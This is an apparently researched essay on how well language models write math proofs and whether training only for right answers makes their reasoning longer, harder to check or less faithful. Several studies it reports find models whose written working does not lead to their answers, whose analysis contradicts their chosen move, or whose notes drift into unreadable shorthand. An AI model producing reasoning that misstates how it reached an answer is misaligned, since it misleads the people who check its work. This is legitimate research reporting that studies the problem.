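One example is the geometry problem from the previous section on which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote twice as much as Gemini 3 Flash. Lines from one corner of an 11-sided polygon divide it into nine triangles, each with area 1 and an angle at that corner whose cosine is 12/13. The perimeter is 20, and the task is to find the sum S of the two sides that meet at the corner. Both models work out that the lines alternate between two lengths whose product is 26/5, and that the other nine sides all have length √(S² − 20). The perimeter then gives S +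 9√(S² − 20) = 20, so S = (9√5 − 1)/4.

Gemini 3.1 Pro describes what it will do before doing it, states each formula in general form before substituting numbers, and includes a separate step for "Formatting the solution". Unlike Gemini 3 Flash, it also checks that squaring the equation has not introduced a false solution. The proof doesn't need this check, because the problem assumes the polygon exists and only one positive value of S remains, but a cautious reader might still appreciate it.

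Differences in calculation are easiest to see in geometry, where many models put the figure on a coordinate grid and find the answer through lengthy calculation. In one ProofRank problem, triangle XYZ has XY = YZ and a 20° angle at Y. Point P lies on segment XZ, with XP half as long as PZ, and Q is the foot of the perpendicular from Z to line YP. The task is to find angle XQY.

GLM-5 put Y at the origin, which filled the rest of its proof with expressions in cos 20° and sin 20°. Qwen3.5-397B put the origin at the midpoint of XZ, so the two halves of the triangle mirrored each other and most of those expressions never arose. Two annotators independently judged GLM-5's proof more verbose and heavier in calculation, and Qwen's more elegant. They rated the two equal on insight and conceptual difficulty, since both are coordinate calculations.

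A proof with a circle needs hardly any calculation. Let M be the midpoint of XZ. Angles YMZ and YQZ are both right angles, so M and Q lie on the circle with diameter YZ. If XZ has length 6, then PX = 2, PM = 1 and PZ = 4. The lines from P through M and Q meet the circle again at Z and Y, so a standard theorem gives PQ × PY = PM × PZ = 4, which equals PX². Triangles PXQ and PYX are therefore similar, so angle PQX equals angle PXY, which is 80°. Angles PQX and XQY form a straight line, so angle XQY is 100°.

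Ratings are averages, so the model with the higher rating still loses some comparisons. GPT-5.4 is almost three times as accurate as Qwen3.5-397B and has a higher rating for computational ease, but the rating gap implies that it should win only about 59% of the time. It lost on a problem in which someone rolls a blank die six times and puts stickers numbered 1 to 6, in order, on whichever face lands on top, covering any sticker already there. The task is to find the probability that exactly one face stays blank, given that stickers 2, 4 and 6 are all visible at the end.

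Qwen counted the ways to choose the blank face, the face that comes up twice, and the two rolls where it does. GPT-5.4 fixed the faces for rolls 2, 4 and 6 and used inclusion–exclusion on the other three rolls, adding and subtracting overlapping counts. Both got 9/20. GPT-5.4's proof was shorter (479 words to Qwen's 539), but both annotators found it more verbose because it set out routine counting item by item. They also found it more calculation-heavy, more elegant and more insightful.

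In another of the published pairs, the shorter proof is wrong. A runner on a circular track of length 1 receives a list of distances, all less than some limit C, and chooses a direction for each run. The problem asks for the largest C for which he can always leave some point of the track untouched. The answer is 1/2, and to prove it, a model has to show that for any larger C, some list forces him to cover the whole track.

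Gemini 3 Flash's proof used two runs of the same length, slightly over 1/2, and relied on the false claim that they cover the track whichever way the runner turns. If he turns back for the second run, he retraces the first and leaves nearly half the track untouched. GPT-5.4's proof alternated between two different lengths, a and b, both over 1/2. Two runs in the same direction would cover the track, so the runner has to turn round every time to avoid this. But then each pair of runs moves him further in one direction by the difference between a and b, so he eventually covers the whole track.

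Petrov and colleagues present both proofs as correct, and their annotators disagreed about which was harder to follow. GPT-5.4 used more symbols and algebra, but its proof needs some of that algebra to be valid. ProofRank's completeness check can miss the error of leaving out such necessary steps. If such errors are common, they make models that write short, confident arguments look better than they are.

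### Where the models hardly differ

The models differ little in the cognitive simplicity or diversity of their proofs. On diversity, the top model should beat the bottom one only about 63% of the time, and on cognitive simplicity only slightly more often.

A win rate near 50% shows only that neither model's ideas are consistently much simpler than the other's. Their proofs may still differ widely on individual problems, with each model writing the simpler one about half the time. A model also doesn't seem to need high accuracy to get a high rating. Petrov and colleagues rated Qwen3-8B, a small model that was not among the main 13 and solved only about 31 problems. On those problems, its cognitive simplicity rating was 1324, within the margin of error of GPT-5.4's leading 1338.

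All 13 models tend to reuse the same technique when they solve a problem several times. If three of a model's four solutions share a technique and the fourth uses another, the entropy is 0.56, and no model averages more than 0.41. Weaker models have less room for variety because fewer of their solutions are correct. But GPT-5.6 Sol ranked tenth in diversity even though it got 3.8 of its four attempts right on average, apparently because it keeps using one good method.

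### Do more accurate models write better proofs?

Across the 13 models, accuracy has a rank correlation of between 0.2 and 0.3 with conciseness, computational ease and cognitive simplicity, and about 0.4 with diversity. A value of 0 would mean that the two rankings are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. Accuracy's correlation with adaptivity is about 0.9, which is expected because adaptivity counts only correct proofs as successes.

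With so few models, the weak correlations are very uncertain. An estimate of 0.3 from 13 models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7. That range is probably too narrow, because it is calculated as if the models were independent, and eight of them come from OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek. One company's writing style can therefore sway the result. Leaving out Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two wordiest models, raises the correlation between accuracy and conciseness from 0.23 to 0.52.

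The three most accurate models nevertheless take first place on every measure except diversity. DeepSeek-V4-Pro leads on conciseness and computational ease, GPT-5.4 on cognitive simplicity, and GPT-5.6 Sol on adaptivity. Together they take the top three places on computational ease and three of the top four on cognitive simplicity. The judge might favour other OpenAI models, but this is unlikely to explain much, since the judge ranked DeepSeek-V4-Pro first on computational ease and itself eighth.

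The pattern reverses among the other ten models, where the correlation with accuracy is about −0.6 for both computational ease and cognitive simplicity, and −0.3 for conciseness. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GLM-5 are among the more accurate of the ten and write the heaviest proofs, while Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3 Flash are the least accurate and write the lightest. This is weak evidence, because choosing where to split a list after seeing the results can usually produce a pattern. But it does show that a weak overall correlation can hide different patterns at the top of the table and further down.

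The completeness check may also weaken the link between accuracy and conciseness, since a model that tends to write short proofs will sometimes leave out a necessary step, which lowers its accuracy.

### What the newer models changed

The first version of the paper, from May 2026, covered ten models. Its abstract, which still appears in the conference listing, reported "significant trade-offs between proof-quality metrics and correctness". One example was Qwen3.5-397B, which came second on computational ease and last on accuracy. Petrov and colleagues attributed its high rating largely to more elegant ideas, such as avoiding brute force in geometry, and described its low accuracy as the trade-off.

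Even those results were weak evidence of a trade-off. GPT-5.4 ranked first on both accuracy and computational ease, and across models, accuracy had about zero correlation with either conciseness or computational ease. If models generally had to give up accuracy to write shorter or computationally easier proofs, those correlations should have been negative. The first version had better evidence from a separate experiment, in which two models lost about 15% of their accuracy when told to be concise. That experiment tested the effect of requesting a style, though, and doesn't explain why Qwen solves fewer problems than GPT-5.4 without such a request.

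The revision added GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The first two are more accurate than Qwen and write proofs that are lighter in calculation, so Qwen fell to fourth on computational ease. They also displaced Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which had been the most concise model despite solving far fewer problems than either. Gemini 3.7 Flash was also highly accurate, but its proofs were long and heavy in calculation. The correlations of accuracy with conciseness and computational ease rose from about zero to between 0.2 and 0.3, a change well within the uncertainty. The correlation with diversity fell from about 0.7 to 0.4, mainly because the most accurate model was now one of the least varied.

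Petrov and colleagues now put less weight on trade-offs in their advice on reading the results. They emphasize that models differ in ways a correctness score can't measure, and recommend using ProofRank to match a model to a purpose instead of looking for one winner. This fits the ratings better, because accuracy doesn't rule out concision. Some accurate models in the table write concise proofs, and others write bloated ones.

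### Methods that people did not post

Petrov and colleagues also compared the models' methods with people's by grouping correct solutions from both according to their main technique. In the revised paper, 24% of the correct model solutions used a main technique that no human solution used, compared with 31% in the first version. The first version also found that 40% of human solutions matched no model solution.

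Many of the model solutions with no human match were in geometry and number theory. In geometry, models often used complex numbers, trigonometry or coordinates, and in number theory they used obscure techniques from the literature. In the first version, 47.3% of GPT-5.4's geometry solutions and 45.0% of Gemini 3 Flash's number theory solutions had no human match.

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the same preference in geometry in a larger comparison, *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*. They collected 4,895 hard competition problems, each with one human and one model solution, and labelled every solution with strategies from a list of 30. People relied more on adding lines or points to a figure, chasing angles and using symmetry, while models relied more on algebra and coordinates. The gap was widest in geometry and much smaller in algebra and number theory. This seems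 to conflict with ProofRank's many unmatched number theory solutions, but the strategies are so broad that solutions using an obscure theorem and a famous one would probably get the same label.

How often models choose a method is a poor guide to how much it would help them reach a right answer. Liang and colleagues gave two small models one strategy at a time as a hint, taken from either a human or a model solution. Hints about coordinates, a method models use, often worked better when they came from a model solution, particularly in geometry. Hints about similar or congruent triangles worked better when they came from a human solution, even though models seldom use that method.

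These results don't show that models are inventing mathematics. ProofRank's human solutions come from official sources and from posts on Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. People have little reason to post a routine coordinate calculation when someone has already posted a neat argument, so even a centuries-old method can be missing from the collection. The number theory techniques came from published literature. A larger collection of human solutions would almost certainly match more of the models' work.

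The number of different methods also depends on how coders distinguish them. *Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a child who has 2 red, 3 blue and 4 green cubes and builds a tower of 8. One way to count the possible towers is to arrange all nine cubes and remove the last, which gives 9!/(2! × 3! × 4!) = 1,260. Another is to count the towers that leave out a red, a blue or a green cube separately and add the results, 280 + 420 + 560, which gives the same total. GPT-5.4 started from all 3⁸ colourings of the tower and used inclusion–exclusion to remove those with too many cubes of one colour. The coders classed this as the second method, but a stricter coder could have called it a third.

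Yang and colleagues sorted human solutions to 80 American school competition problems into 217 strategies, then asked four models to solve each problem in as many different ways as they could. All four had solved at least 95% of the problems when asked for a single solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 184 distinct valid strategies, DeepSeek-V3.2 152, GPT-5.4 151 and Claude Opus 4.6 110. Gemini therefore found two thirds more strategies than Claude, although their accuracy differed by at most five percentage points.

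Together the four models found 50 strategies that were not in the human set, but each model found fewer strategies in total than people had posted. Comparing totals puts the models at a disadvantage, because the human total combines the work of many contributors and each model answered only once. Repeated runs narrowed the gap, but after three runs on 20 of the problems, the strongest model had still found only 39 of the 55 human strategies.

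### Why accuracy may not be the cause

ProofRank's table includes an older and a newer model from each of three companies, so it shows what changed as their models became more accurate.

| Older and newer model | Accuracy | Conciseness | Computational ease | Cognitive simplicity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | +7.1 points | +649 | +43 | −82 | −101 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 to V4-Pro | +24.1 points | +829 | +648 | +40 | −65 |
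| Gemini 3 Flash to 3.7 Flash | +41.4 points | −654 | −408 | −151 | +133 |

Rating changes of less than about 60 points could be noise. The larger changes go in both directions. OpenAI's and DeepSeek's newer models are much more concise than their older ones. Google's newer model made the biggest gain in accuracy, but it is much wordier than the older one and relies more on calculation. If higher accuracy alone made proofs longer or shorter, all three families should have moved the same way.

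The companies also changed much else between releases, probably including the style they were aiming for. Gemini 3 Flash allows a closer comparison, because Petrov and colleagues also ran a version labelled "low", apparently the same model with less reasoning. The low version's accuracy was 16.5%, against 29.8% for the full version. The full version's proofs also relied less on calculation, with an expected win rate of 69%, but were slightly less concise. More reasoning seems to have improved accuracy and one quality of the proofs while slightly worsening another.

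There is strong evidence that equally accurate models can write proofs that differ greatly in length and amount of calculation, but only weak evidence that the proofs can differ greatly in the simplicity of their ideas. This evidence doesn't show that the pursuit of correct answers caused those differences.

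## Does training only for right answers make solutions harder to check or less sound?

Training experiments can show how training for right answers affects the writing, which ProofRank's comparisons of finished models cannot. In most of these experiments, rewarding only right answers made the written working harder to check or left it inconsistent with the answer, but in some it made the reasoning sounder. Nearly all used small or old models, and they measured the working rather than a response written afterwards for a reader.

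### What happens to a property the reward ignores

A training update makes every part of a rewarded attempt more likely, including parts that contributed nothing to the right answer. When the reward depends only on the final answer, training therefore makes solutions clearer only if clear solutions reach the right answer more often. If a model does better when it tries each problem four ways and leaves all four on the page, training produces more solutions like that. Developers usually add a small penalty for moving far from the starting model, which slows every kind of drift without protecting any particular property.

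Training only for right answers gives soundness some protection that it doesn't give clarity, because unsound methods tend to produce wrong answers eventually. For example, if you place points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, so that no three lines cross at one point, then one to five points divide the inside into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. This pattern suggests 32 regions for six points, but the answer is 31. A model that guesses from patterns gets the sum of the first 50 odd numbers right but this problem wrong, so over many problems it should receive less reward than a model that proves its answers.

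In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem based on a similar argument about GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO samples a group of attempts at one problem. It calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

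Suppose that a share p of the attempts reason correctly. Correct reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α, and flawed reasoning with probability β. In a large group, the average reward is μ = pα + (1 − p)β, the standard deviation is σ = √(μ(1 − μ)), and the average advantages are:

Correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

Flawed reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

Whenever α is greater than β, the update favours correct reasoning, even though nobody has looked at the reasoning.

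The strength of this effect depends on the gap between α and β. With p = 0.3 and α = 0.9, on a hard problem where flawed reasoning succeeds 20% of the time, the average advantages are about +1.00 for sound reasoning and −0.43 for flawed reasoning. On an easy problem where flawed reasoning succeeds 85% of the time, they shrink to about +0.10 and −0.04, and the reward hardly distinguishes good reasoning from bad. Wen and colleagues accept that α may even fall below β when a bias from earlier training happens to give right answers. Training then reinforces the flawed reasoning. Neither probability depends on whether a reader can follow the argument, so the theorem doesn't imply that solutions will stay legible.

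### Forty-five seconds per solution

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that outcome-only training harms legibility. The OpenAI researchers first lightly fine-tuned a model from the GPT-4 family on mathematical text that included derivations written by people, so its early solutions looked fairly human. They then trained it on grade-school word problems, with a reward that depended only on the final answer.

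Accuracy rose to a high level, but the solutions grew longer because the model solved each question in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible while still ending in the right answer. After about 8,000 training steps, accuracy dropped abruptly because the solutions had reached the maximum length.

The researchers then showed human contractors solutions from the start of training, from step 3,000 and from step 7,000. The contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, and were told to judge the whole solution, not just the answer. They reliably told right solutions from wrong ones when the solutions came from the start of training. They were slower and less accurate with solutions from the trained model. The decline was largest on questions that the model could not solve reliably, where readers most need to catch mistakes.

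This is good evidence that the training made solutions harder to check, but it is less clear why. A contractor with 45 seconds to read four solutions may run out of time even if each is clear, and might do much better with ten minutes. Kirchner and colleagues saw both repetition and unintelligible writing in the samples they read, but the time limit makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

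### Training a model to be checkable

Kirchner and colleagues also trained for legibility directly. To have something they could optimize, they defined it as checkability, which combines completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the model's solutions are correct and a verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a model of the same kind could write, so here the term describes the verifier rather than an argument. Both conditions are needed because a verifier could avoid rejecting correct solutions by accepting everything, or be sound by rejecting everything, and would be useless either way. Real models can meet both conditions only approximately.

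The prover-verifier game trains two models in alternation. The prover writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier judges them. In the most fully described run, the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size. In each round, the verifier first learns from labelled examples to score right solutions above wrong ones. The prover then learns to write solutions that are right and also score well. The prover also has an adversarial role, in which it writes wrong solutions for the verifier to learn from.

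Over several rounds, the prover became much more accurate, and contractors checked its solutions faster and with fewer mistakes. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the starting model's. The researchers were surprised that the training made solutions easier for people to check, since only a small language model had checked them during training.

The checkable prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for right answers, at about 60% compared with about 80% (Kim and Lee, 2026, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*). This gap of about 20 percentage points is the legibility tax, the accuracy a model loses when it learns to be checkable as well as correct.

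Part of the tax may come from the design of the reward. For each problem, Kirchner and colleagues gave a positive reward to right solutions whose verifier scores were above the batch's average, and −1 to any solution below the average, even a right one. They chose this design, which puts convincingness ahead of correctness, because an alternative that put correctness first trained less well. The tax might also depend on the size of the verifier. A verifier as large as the prover produced accurate solutions that were hard to check, while one with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable and left the prover weak.

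The 20 points also depend on which versions of the models the researchers compared. Stopping the outcome-only training earlier would have produced lower accuracy but more legible solutions, and they knew of no principled rule for when to stop.

A more basic problem is that the text the model used to find the answer was also the finished solution that the contractors read. A mathematician who had to hand in rough notes as the final proof would probably write neater notes and try fewer ideas. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their measurement may exaggerate the tax for this reason, and suggest training one model to maximize accuracy and a second to turn its working into something people can check.

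### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver only for right answers, froze it, and trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite its solutions. The translator learns through a version of the prover-verifier game in which it has to keep the solver's answer, even if it is wrong, while making the solution easier for a small verifier to check.

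On 1,024 grade-school problems, the solver got 57.0% right, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were right. A single model that Kim and Lee trained with their version of the older game got only 22.3%. In their experiment, separating solving from translating removed almost all of the accuracy loss that came with making solutions easier to check.

However, the translator could hardly have lost much accuracy, because the reward required its answer to match the solver's, which it did 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee noticed that the translations became shorter and more structured as training went on, but they didn't test whether human readers found them easier to check. The solver was also wrong on 43% of the problems, and the translator has to preserve those answers too. The reward discourages highly convincing write-ups of wrong answers, but only a test with readers could show whether a tidy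 rewrite makes an error easier to see or to miss.

The models were also small. The solver and translator came from Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023, and the verifier had 1.5 billion parameters. The comparison is also rather harsh on the older game. In Kim and Lee's version of it, accuracy fell almost 35 points below the solver's, compared with about 20 in the original, and the model had to write its proof without reasoning first. They say this restriction could have been another main cause of the drop. If so, letting that model think before writing might recover much of the accuracy without a separate translator.

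### Better chess moves, worse analysis

Checking reasoning by hand is slow and expensive, so some researchers use tasks where a program can do it. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models analyse a chess position in writing and then name the best move. They first fine-tuned each model on 10,000 synthetic analyses in a fixed format, each assessing up to three candidate moves. For each move, the analysis gives details such as whether it captures a piece, how play would probably continue and how likely the player is to win. A program can extract each claim and compare it with the output of Stockfish, a strong chess engine.

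They then trained two copies of the same fine-tuned model, rewarding one for the quality of its move and the other for both the quality of its move and correct claims in its analysis. They call the second method verifiable process supervision.

| Model and training | Best move found | Win-rate error | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned only | 0.212 | 0.310 | 0.961 |
| Qwen3-8B, outcome-only reward | 0.534 | 0.452 | 0.721 |
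| Qwen3-8B, claims also rewarded | 0.536 | 0.218 | 0.978 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, fine-tuned only | 0.215 | 0.346 | 0.978 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, outcome-only reward | 0.541 | 0.732 | 0.312 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, claims also rewarded | 0.545 | 0.286 | 0.985 |

Win-rate error is the average absolute difference between the chance of winning in the model's output and Stockfish's estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1. Consistency is the share of positions in which the model chooses the move with the highest chance of winning in its own analysis.

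Outcome-only training made both models more than twice as likely to find the best move, but made their analysis worse. The Llama-based model chose a move that contradicted its own analysis in almost 70% of positions. Its win-rate error was 0.732, whereas writing "50%" every time could never be off by more than 0.5. Qwen3-8B often analysed the same move twice, so the average number of different candidate moves in its analysis fell from 2.20 to 1.65.

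A person who only wants a good move should prefer the outcome-only model to the fine-tuned one. But its written analysis would be a poor way for a student to learn why a move is good, and the student could not use it to tell which moves to trust. The training evidently improved the model's choice of moves without making that choice depend on the comparison it wrote down.

The model that also received a reward for its claims found the best move just as often, and its analysis became more accurate than before reinforcement learning. Its total reward is:

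R = R_format + R_accuracy + λ(w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K)

Each r is a score from 0 to 1 for one type of claim, such as captures or win rates, and λ sets how much the claims count relative to the move. The weights w add up to 1 and change during training so that the types of claim the model most often gets wrong count for more. Otherwise, a model could get most of the reward by reporting captures correctly and never learn to estimate a win rate.

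The experiment showed no legibility tax, but it tested whether claims were true, not whether people could follow them. Kim and colleagues also asked three LLM judges to rate the writing. At the same accuracy, Qwen3-8B with process supervision scored 3.42 out of 5 and an outcome-only version scored 2.58. But the outcome-only version was not trained on the 10,000 formatted examples, so the format may account for much of the difference.

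The researchers repeated the experiment on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters. Outcome-only training raised accuracy from 44.6% to 76.0%, but the share of solutions whose final answer matched the conclusion of the working fell from 82.1% to 62.1%. On at least 14% of the problems, then, the model must have given the right answer after working that did not lead to it. The paper's abstract says that step-by-step arithmetic also got worse, but the reported share of correct calculations rose slightly, from 63.8% to 65.8%. With process supervision, accuracy was 76.3%, 90.5% of the calculations were correct, and 88.9% of the answers matched the working.

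### When training makes reasoning sounder

Wen and colleagues found the opposite effect in a larger model. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained further using outcome-only rewards, giving each up to 1,024 attempts at every problem from AIME, an American high-school math contest. With enough attempts, the original model caught up with the further-trained one, and sometimes overtook it, in the share of problems it answered correctly at least once.

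Whether a model reaches the right answer at least once in many attempts is a weak measure of its reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has about a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. When Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead however many attempts they allowed. They read many of the untrained model's solutions and found that it often reached the right answer through flawed reasoning.

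An 8-billion-parameter model did most of the grading. It graded each solution several times, and the result held even when the researchers counted reasoning as correct only if every grading agreed that it was. They also checked its grades by hand on some of the hardest problems. An LLM judge this small will still miss errors, and it may miss more of them in solutions written in the orderly style of a trained model, but the gap was large.

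The researchers then repeated the training themselves to see when the improvement appeared. Among solutions with the right answer, the share with sound reasoning began to rise almost immediately. But after 180 steps, a substantial share of the solutions to easier training questions still contained flawed reasoning, even though nearly all the answers were right. This fits their formula, since the reward can do little to remove bad reasoning that usually gives the right answer.

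Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, show how much the effect varies with the task. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 tasks, including geometry, algorithms and number puzzles, rewarding only correct final answers. To test whether the model's working was enough to support an answer, they deleted the answer from it and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. The working counted as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini reached the same answer both times. This test is lenient because working can pass with steps missing.

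Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks. The researchers also tested whether the model's answer depended on its working, by cutting the working off at different points and measuring how much the probability of the final answer changed. The dependence fell on 19 tasks. On 18 tasks, it was close to zero by the end of training, so the answer was effectively fixed before the model wrote any working.

Both measures reliably improved only on the tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. In one geometry task, the trained model wrote out the equations of lines and calculated where they met, and a reader could follow this to the answer. In a task of rearranging matrices, it became more accurate while its working shrank to a vague plan. Yu and colleagues suspected that the model did not need working for tasks like this, so they trained another version to answer directly. On the tasks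 where the working had become least useful, the direct version did about as well or better.

Wen's and Yu's results are compatible. A model that cannot already solve a hard competition problem has few shortcuts to the answer, so training for right answers rewards careful reasoning and strengthens it. When a model can learn to produce the answer directly, training does not reward the reasoning, which may get worse. The chess results also fit this explanation, since a model can learn to recognize a strong move without calculating its consequences. But the experiments also differ in model size, training data and how they measure reasoning, so testing the explanation would require an experiment that varies only how much the task rewards careful reasoning.

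### Ways to keep the working useful

Yu and colleagues found two remedies. The first was giving the model a small set of high-quality worked examples before reinforcement learning, which greatly increased both measures, and they continued to improve during the training that followed. The second was adding the two measures to the reward, which made the working more useful even without the examples and matched the final accuracy of outcome-only training. Across the 40 tasks, sufficiency before and after outcome-only training had a rank correlation of 0.62, so a model that began with clear working tended to keep it.

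Rewarding intermediate steps can also make solutions less sound, as Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) found in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* with a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. They rewarded one version for the share of its steps that matched a reference solution, and another only for its final answer. The step-rewarded version was more accurate (63.7% against 53.8%). But when the researchers checked 45 solutions from each version for contradictions, unsupported jumps and other logical faults, only 22% of the step-rewarded version's solutions were valid, compared with 40% for the outcome-only version. The abstract says that the step reward produced more valid steps, which seems to conflict with these results.

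With 45 problems, the difference between 22% and 40% is 10 solutions against 18. This could be chance, though the likely cause is that the step-rewarded model wrote long chains of calculations that were often individually correct but repeated or contradicted one another. A version trained with 90% of its reward based on the steps and 10% on the answer produced valid reasoning 60% of the time and had an accuracy of 61.1%. Kim and colleagues avoided the problem on GSM8K by also rewarding agreement between the working and the answer.

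*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) kept a reward based only on the final answer but changed how the model produced its attempts. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote each solution together with a frozen copy of itself, and a coin flip decided which of them wrote each word. Only the unfrozen model learned from the reward. If it wrote something the weaker copy could not continue sensibly, the joint solution would probably fail, so the reward favored text that the copy could continue.

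On competition mathematics, the tandem model alone was as accurate as a model with ordinary outcome-only training. The researchers then had each trained model alternate reasoning steps with the frozen copy, and measured how often at least one of four attempts succeeded. The ordinary model kept 94.3% of its solo score, and the tandem model kept 99.8%. The frozen copy also predicted the words of the tandem model's working somewhat better, except on AIME problems.

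Strange working could be a by-product of higher accuracy or one of its causes. Jiao and colleagues cite analyses that trace part of the benefit of reinforcement learning to the words where the trained model departs furthest from the original. If the strange parts make the model more accurate, making them more conventional should lower its accuracy. Accuracy did not fall in these results, which suggests that much of this model's drift was unnecessary. But the drift was modest to begin with, since the ordinary model lost less than 6% of its score with a weaker partner. Jiao and colleagues also did not test the ability to spot an error in an argument, which is different from the ability to continue it.

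### Larger models and hidden traces

Evidence from larger models is less direct. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, using reinforcement learning without first training it on worked examples. R1-Zero became strong at mathematics, but its working was hard to read and mixed languages. For the better-known DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added examples before reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues see this as a way to correct weaknesses in the starting model's reasoning. It is also the first of the remedies that Yu and colleagues later tested on small models.

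Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, studied 12 open models, some of them large. They gave a weak model the first part of a stronger model's reasoning trace, let it finish the problem and recorded whether its answer was right. They repeated this with longer and longer parts of the trace and averaged the results. A trace that leaves out steps only a strong model can fill in should score badly. On mathematics and logic problems, the score helped predict how well weak models could check a trace.

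GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, at 81%, but its traces ranked 11th for usefulness to weaker models. Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and usefulness, and write in their abstract that the highest-performing models rank lowest. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third on accuracy, produced traces that ranked first and third for usefulness. The correlation between the 12 models' overall rankings on accuracy and usefulness is only about −0.17, which is too weak to distinguish from chance. Like ProofRank, the study compares finished models, so it cannot show how training affected them.

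The newest models can write working that looks strange to people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, while playing a set of unfamiliar games, the model carried notes from one stage to the next in a compact algebraic shorthand it had invented for the purpose. ARC Prize had seen similar behaviour in other models but found these notes unusually precise and dense. If the shorthand helps the model keep track of a game, it may suit a user who never has to read it. The example doesn't show whether outcome-only rewards led the model to write this way.

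None of the training experiments above tested people on the final responses users usually see, which are written after a separate, hidden trace. Outcome-only training could still affect these responses, because the reward depends only on the answer, not on the trace or the explanation in the response. But a final response doesn't have to include the search for a solution, and companies usually train models to give final responses other qualities as well. In ProofRank, which scores only final responses, some of the most accurate models wrote the most concise proofs.

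Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared reasoning traces with summaries and explanations written from them, using questions about which events in a short passage happened at the same time. One group of 25 people read traces from DeepSeek-R1, and two other groups of 25 read either summaries or explanations that GPT-4o-mini had written from those traces. Participants rated whether they could follow each step without confusion on a five-point scale, giving the traces 3.46, the explanations 4.28 and the summaries 4.54. The traces also took more mental effort, at 4.65 compared with less than 3 for the summaries or explanations.

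Traces can therefore be hard for people to read and still be useful to other models. In the same study, three of four small models learned more from DeepSeek-R1's traces than from any of the more readable texts, and Roytburg and colleagues found those traces among the most helpful to weaker models. Kirchner and colleagues found that text a small model can check is also easier for people to check, but this link with human readers may not hold for every measure based on small models.

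A clearer rewrite of a reasoning trace can be more pleasant to read, but Bhambri and colleagues asked people for ratings and did not test whether readers could find mistakes. A summary of fewer than 100 words, the length they requested, may be easy to follow partly because it omits the step where the reasoning went wrong.

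## Does training for right answers make output longer?

Training for right answers sometimes makes a model's output much longer and sometimes shrinks it almost to nothing. Which happens seems to depend on how the training algorithm spreads the reward over a solution, how often the model fails, and whether writing out its working helps it reach the answer. Training on human preferences can also double the length of replies, so rewards for correctness are not the only cause of verbosity.

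### Three kinds of length

Output can grow through a longer reasoning trace, a longer final response, or more padding, which is text that adds nothing to the argument. Suppose a model writes a 3,000-word trace and then a 200-word proof, including 50 words of padding that restate the problem and announce the result. A user who pays by the word pays for 3,200 words but reads only the 200 in the proof.

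ProofRank's conciseness measure estimates the padding in a final response, but most training studies count every token the model writes. For a reasoning model, most of those tokens are in the reasoning trace. A token count doesn't show whether the extra text is repetition or catches an error.

The best-known example of output growing longer is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose responses lengthened during training while its accuracy rose. Many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argued that a flaw in the training algorithm may have caused part of the growth. They also found that the model DeepSeek started from already wrote things like "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning, and that more self-reflection in R1-Zero did not necessarily mean higher accuracy.

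### How GRPO favours long wrong answers

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO, the algorithm from the previous section that gives each attempt i at a problem an advantage Aᵢ, based on how its reward compares with the group's. Leaving out the optional penalty for drifting from the starting model, GRPO changes the model to increase:

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ)

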